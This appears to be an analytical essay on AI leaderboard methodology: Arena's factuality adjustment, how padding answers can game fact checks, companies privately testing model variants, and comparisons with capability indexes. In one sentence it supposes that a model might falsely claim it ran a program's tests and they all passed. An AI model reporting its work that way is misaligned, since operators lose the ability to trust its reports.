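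Both fits use the same votes, so they share most of their random error. A change in a model's rating between them can therefore be reliable even when it is much smaller than the published confidence interval. To measure the uncertainty of that change, the operator can resample the battles many times, run both fits on each sample, and see how much the difference varies.

A ranking that changes little under style control can still reward bad answers, because style control doesn't adjust for a confident tone or, in web development, an attractive page. Arena argues that clear presentation is part of a good answer, and that the problem is polish that hides mistakes. Checking answers for factual errors addresses that problem directly.

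### How Arena adds fact checks to the scores

Voters seldom have time to verify what they read. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, re-examined 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer had made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so it has an interest in finding fault with free ones, and Chiang and colleagues found much higher agreement, between 73% and 83%. The two results are hard to reconcile unless Surge AI looked at much closer contests or applied a stricter standard.

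In July 2026 Arena added an optional factuality adjustment to its text and web-search leaderboards. It works in five steps:

1. Arena picks battles at random and splits both answers into single claims.
2. It keeps the claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The age of the US president qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance does not.
3. AI agents search the web for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena then corrects these probabilities using a set of claims that it has already verified.
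4. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin counts as a clearer win.
5. A single Bradley–Terry fit combines the factual comparisons with the human votes.

In the fourth step, the result for answer A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(average for A − average for B)/T))

where T sets how quickly a difference in accuracy turns into a clear win. Arena chose T so that the factual results vary as much as the votes do.

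The fifth step looks for the scores that best explain both kinds of result. It minimises

0.75 × (error on votes) + 0.25 × (error on factual comparisons) + a small penalty on extreme scores

where "error" means how improbable the scores make the recorded results. Arena has millions of votes but only about 130,000 fact-checked text battles, so the 25% weight only makes sense if the fit averages each error over its own battles. Otherwise the votes would swamp the fact checks.

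If two models met only each other, the fitted chance of winning would be almost exactly the weighted average of their two results. Suppose A wins 55% of the votes but averages only 0.40 in the factual comparisons:

0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.51

A's lead falls from 35 points to about 9. A model with a 26-point lead in the votes would lose it if its factual average fell below 0.39. Arena expects the 25% weight to keep inaccurate models out of first place, and it probably will when the leaders are this close together. But a model that won 65% of the votes would stay ahead unless it lost nearly every factual comparison.

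### One battle under the factual rules

Suppose a visitor asks for a short history of the Eiffel Tower. Answer A makes five claims, and the agents estimate the probability that each is true at 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and, for a wrong date, 0.20. The average is 0.80. Answer B makes two claims, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, for an average of 0.96. The visitor votes for A because it is fuller.

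The vote counts as a win for A. In the factual comparison, with T set to 0.1 for illustration, A gets 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or 0.17 of a win, and B gets 0.83. Other rules apply when an answer contains nothing to check:

| Checkable claims in the two answers | Factual result for A |
|---|---|
| A averages 0.80 and B averages 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Only A makes claims, and they are true on the whole | 0.5, a tie |
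| Only A makes claims, and they are false on the whole | a loss |
| Neither makes any | none, and only the vote counts |

These rules never penalise a model for making no claims. Arena relies on the votes to do that, since visitors dislike answers that avoid the question. Without the wrong date, answer A would average 0.95 and get 0.48 of a win against B, but the date reduces that to 0.17. Oddly, the same date would not lower A's result against an answer with no facts.

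Averaging also leaves a way to game the check. If A added five obvious truths, each with a probability of 0.98, its average would rise to 0.89 and its result from 0.17 to 0.33, although it would still contain the wrong date. Voters who like long answers might also reward the padding. An operator could count false claims instead, which would stop padding from improving the result but would penalise useful detail. With either method, a wrong date counts as much as a wrong drug dose unless someone weights the claims by importance.

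### What two million claims showed

Arena's agents had labelled more than two million claims by the time of the launch.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims that are true | 87% | 89% |

Even with 87% of claims accurate, only half of all five-claim answers in Text Arena would be free of errors if errors were spread evenly and independently (0.87⁵ = 0.50). Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the true share of error-free answers is higher, but in many ordinary battles at least one of the two answers must still contain a mistake.

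Across models, factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the votes. OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual but less popular than Anthropic's.

| Effect of giving facts more weight | Models |
|---|---|
| Score rises or stays level | OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models |
| Score falls or stays level | Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models |
| Score falls sharply | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 |

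Most open models also lost points. Voters liked nearly every company's models better over time, but only OpenAI's became steadily more factual. Google's most accurate models were still its Gemini 2.5 series from the previous year.

The weak correlation rules out treating a lead in votes as evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't prove that voters ignore facts. A model that declines to answer makes no factual errors but is unpopular with voters, and any mistakes by the fact-checking agents would also weaken the correlation.

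The fact checks provide little evidence about whether the Expert category ranks models more correctly. Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points on expert prompts, was Anthropic's most factual Opus model until Opus 4.8. Grok 4.1, which lost 25 points on those prompts, was much less accurate than the earlier Grok 4. But each model was compared only with others from its own company, so the checks don't show that Opus 4.5 was more accurate than Grok 4.1, and two models are too few to validate a category.

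An operator could test this properly by calculating the correlation between votes and accuracy separately for each category. If expert prompts help voters find the better answer, the correlation should be stronger for those prompts than for the full leaderboard. Arena reports only how average accuracy varies by field: it is highest in mathematics, fairly high in software, medicine and science, and lowest in legal and government questions.

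If Arena sampled text battles in proportion, only about 7,000 of the 130,000 would be on expert prompts. But fact checks don't require new votes, so Arena could fact-check many more expert battles by using old ones.

### When the fact checker is wrong

Arena's announcement gives no error rate for the agents, and even a small one matters because most claims are true. Suppose the agents mislabel 5% of true claims as false and 5% of false claims as true. If they label 87% of all claims as true, then about 91% would actually be true, and about a third of the claims labeled false would be correct. Arena's correction of the probabilities can fix the overall rate, but it can't identify which claims the agents got wrong.

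Random mistakes in fact-checking pull the factual comparisons towards ties, while mistakes that affect some models more than others distort the ranking. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) concedes that its checking is "very pedantic", more so than an ordinary reader would be. Pedantic checking is harder on a model that gives many exact figures than on one that keeps to generalities. The agents may also share mistakes with models from their own family, as LLM judges do.

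Web searches are least useful for checking highly specialized claims, which is where expert leaderboards most depend on them. A claim about a new experimental method may not appear on any website, or may appear only in an outdated form. The agents do attempt specialized material, since Arena's published examples of checkable claims include a formula from advanced statistics. But an agent can find a page about a formula and still misread it.

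The check cannot catch some important errors. If a model claims that it ran a program's tests and they all passed, no website can confirm it, so the operator has to run them.

Specialists could check a sample of claims by hand to learn how far to trust the adjustment. If the agents' error rate is near 10%, a sample of 400 claims from one category would be enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points. The specialists should also compare error rates across companies, because wrongly flagging one company's claims more often than others' would unfairly lower its models' ratings.

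### Private tests and training on arena data

A model can also do well because its maker has had more practice on the site than its rivals. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this with records of two million battles and 243 models. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and made public only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions in the text arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and 43 counting the vision arena. Google had 10 private versions between January and March 2025, and the academic laboratories had none.

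Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Companies also had unequal access to data. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Over the whole period, Google received about 19% of the site's data and OpenAI about 20%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) shared about 30%. This data is valuable because some prompts recur. Of the prompts submitted in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

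To measure how useful arena data is for training, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same length of time, each with a different share of that data. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard-Auto, a fixed test built from difficult arena prompts.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
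|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had adapted to the arena rather than improved in general. The experiment can't quite prove that, since practice with chat requests may improve a model's answers to new chat requests without teaching it facts for a multiple-choice test. But it shows that a company with arena data can greatly improve its result on a test made from arena prompts, which makes such a test a less independent check on the arena.

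### Arena's reply and the rules since

Arena disputed much of this, replying that any company may test several versions, that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that a fixed test with an LLM judge can't replace live votes. It also responded to a figure of 8.8% for open models, which left out open-weight models, by putting the share at 40.9%. Arena's figure is close to the paper's total of 38.6% for open-weight and fully open models together.

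The sharpest disagreement is over how much private testing raises a score. In one passage, the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions. In another, it reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how different the researchers assumed the versions to be, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports a similarly small effect from a simulation of identical submissions.

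Arena is right about luck, but identical versions can't show what a company gains by entering different versions and keeping the one voters like best. That gain will persist in fresh votes. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but that is true only if the version that wins the most votes is also the best in other respects. Willison objected that Arena's first response didn't address the incentive this gives companies to game the site. He added that the public could learn from unpublished scores how reliably each company builds good models.

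According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and that version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold type and emojis but didn't give the time. The public version of Maverick ranks 260th in Arena's text table of November 2026, behind the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released almost a year before Maverick.

Arena has since changed some of its rules, as its current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, shows.

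| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Arena gives scores of unreleased versions only to the company |
| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three | No fixed cap, only the limits of Arena's system |
| Choose models for battles fairly | Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena can adjust them |
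| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the votes were collected while the model was anonymous. The label stays until enough new votes arrive after release. When a company announces early access on Arena, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

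These rules address lucky scores and switched models. Companies can still choose among private versions, and Arena still gives them conversations from tests of unreleased models to help them improve. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let a company choose its public model's standing instructions, which can shape the tone and layout of every answer. The current version does not mention this option.

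### Whether narrow categories are easier to target

Luck affects scores more in a category with few votes. If a company tests 27 identical versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

| Score used to choose the winner | Votes per version | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 3,000 | 13 points |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 22 points |
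| Expert prompts, 5.5% of 3,000 votes | 165 | 54 points |

New votes reduce this inflation, but they arrive slowly in a small category. When the number of votes has doubled, half the inflation remains. An operator can remove it at once by discarding all votes from before the model's release. Small categories are also easier to manipulate, because a few dishonest votes change the scores more.

Narrow categories also make it clearer what to train for. The seven criteria for hard prompts are public, and anyone can download the models that Arena has used to apply them. A laboratory can therefore find the prompts in its own data that Arena would count as hard and focus its training on them. The full leaderboard is harder to prepare for because it covers so many kinds of request.

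A company that trains its model on thousands of difficult programming questions may end up with a better programming model, which is what the category is supposed to reward. This preparation becomes a problem when the improvement doesn't extend to questions the company hasn't seen. An operator can test for that by splitting the category into prompts that closely resemble older ones and prompts that are new. If a model leads on the familiar prompts but loses on the new ones, the company probably trained it for the category.

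Changes in the mix of prompts affect a category's ratings less than the full leaderboard's, because a category keeps the type of prompt more nearly constant. Singh and colleagues simulated a site that retired one of four models before its mix of prompts changed, and the final ranking differed from the one produced when all four kept competing. Arena's mix has shifted towards hard prompts since 2023, so an old model's overall score partly reflects tasks that are now less common. This advantage matters little when comparing the current leaders, because they all face today's prompts.

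### Comparing the votes with capability indexes

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it describes as an aggregate measure of language models' capability. The index combines results from many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on what arena visitors like. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable.

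Arena's voters ranked these models much lower on 22 November.

| Model | Epoch's index | Arena, all prompts | Arena, Hard Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 8th | 14th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about the same | not in the top 15 | not in the top 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | not in the top 15 | not in the top 15 |

Fable's place is uncertain. It entered the top fifteen only between 18 and 22 November, and Arena lists a model after as few as 1,000 votes, which would give an interval of about ±21 points. Fable was rated 25 points below the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, so its true rating was probably lower, but perhaps only slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been too new to appear.

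Neither excuse applies to GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the text leaderboard since 11 September. That month it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on a second index that doesn't use arena votes (Artificial Analysis, 2026). No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen of either Arena table.

The vote may be missing these models' abilities. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well models perform long tasks with real consequences. Its argument rests mainly on the findings of Singh and colleagues, which concern access to the site more than voters' judgment. The factuality results are better evidence, because in mid-2026 OpenAI's models were more accurate than their vote scores suggested, and they are also the models that Epoch's index rates more highly than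 voters do.

The vote may instead measure qualities such as tone, tact and how directly a model answers. Arena presents its text leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat, and a person who wants a letter to their landlord gains little from a model that can also solve research problems in mathematics. Two models can both be capable enough to write the letter and still differ in these qualities. Benchmarks rarely test them, but they matter to anyone choosing a model for the public.

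Results from other arenas suggest that a model's ranking depends heavily on the kind of task. In September, GPT-6 Astra almost certainly led Arena's web development board, where voters try out working applications. In November, Fable 5.2 led the Coding Index by 107 points. So people respond to these models' strengths when the task calls for those strengths and voters can see the result. The full text ranking is therefore a reasonable measure of what people like in a chat assistant, but a poor measure of what a model can do.

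The same defence is harder to make for the Hard Prompts category, which is meant to isolate demanding work. If it did that well, the models with the best benchmark results should rise in it. Instead, Fable 5.2 fell from 8th to 14th place, and its gap to the leader grew from 25 to 31 points. It scored 1,516 points on hard prompts, below both Fable 5.1 (1,522) and Fable 5 (1,530). Arena tested Fable 5 at a different reasoning setting, and differences this small could be chance, but the scores show no sign of the progress that Epoch's index recorded.

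An operator can run this comparison for any category with the agreement measure, using the index as the reference ranking. The index can also be wrong, because laboratories can train for benchmarks, and a category with many programming questions might agree with it only because the index includes programming tests. When the category and the index disagree about a pair of models, as they do about Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, specialists can rejudge a few hundred of that pair's battles on hard prompts. If they prefer Fable's answers, the voters are missing its advantage, but if they prefer Carbon's, the benchmarks are a worse guide than the votes to that kind of work.
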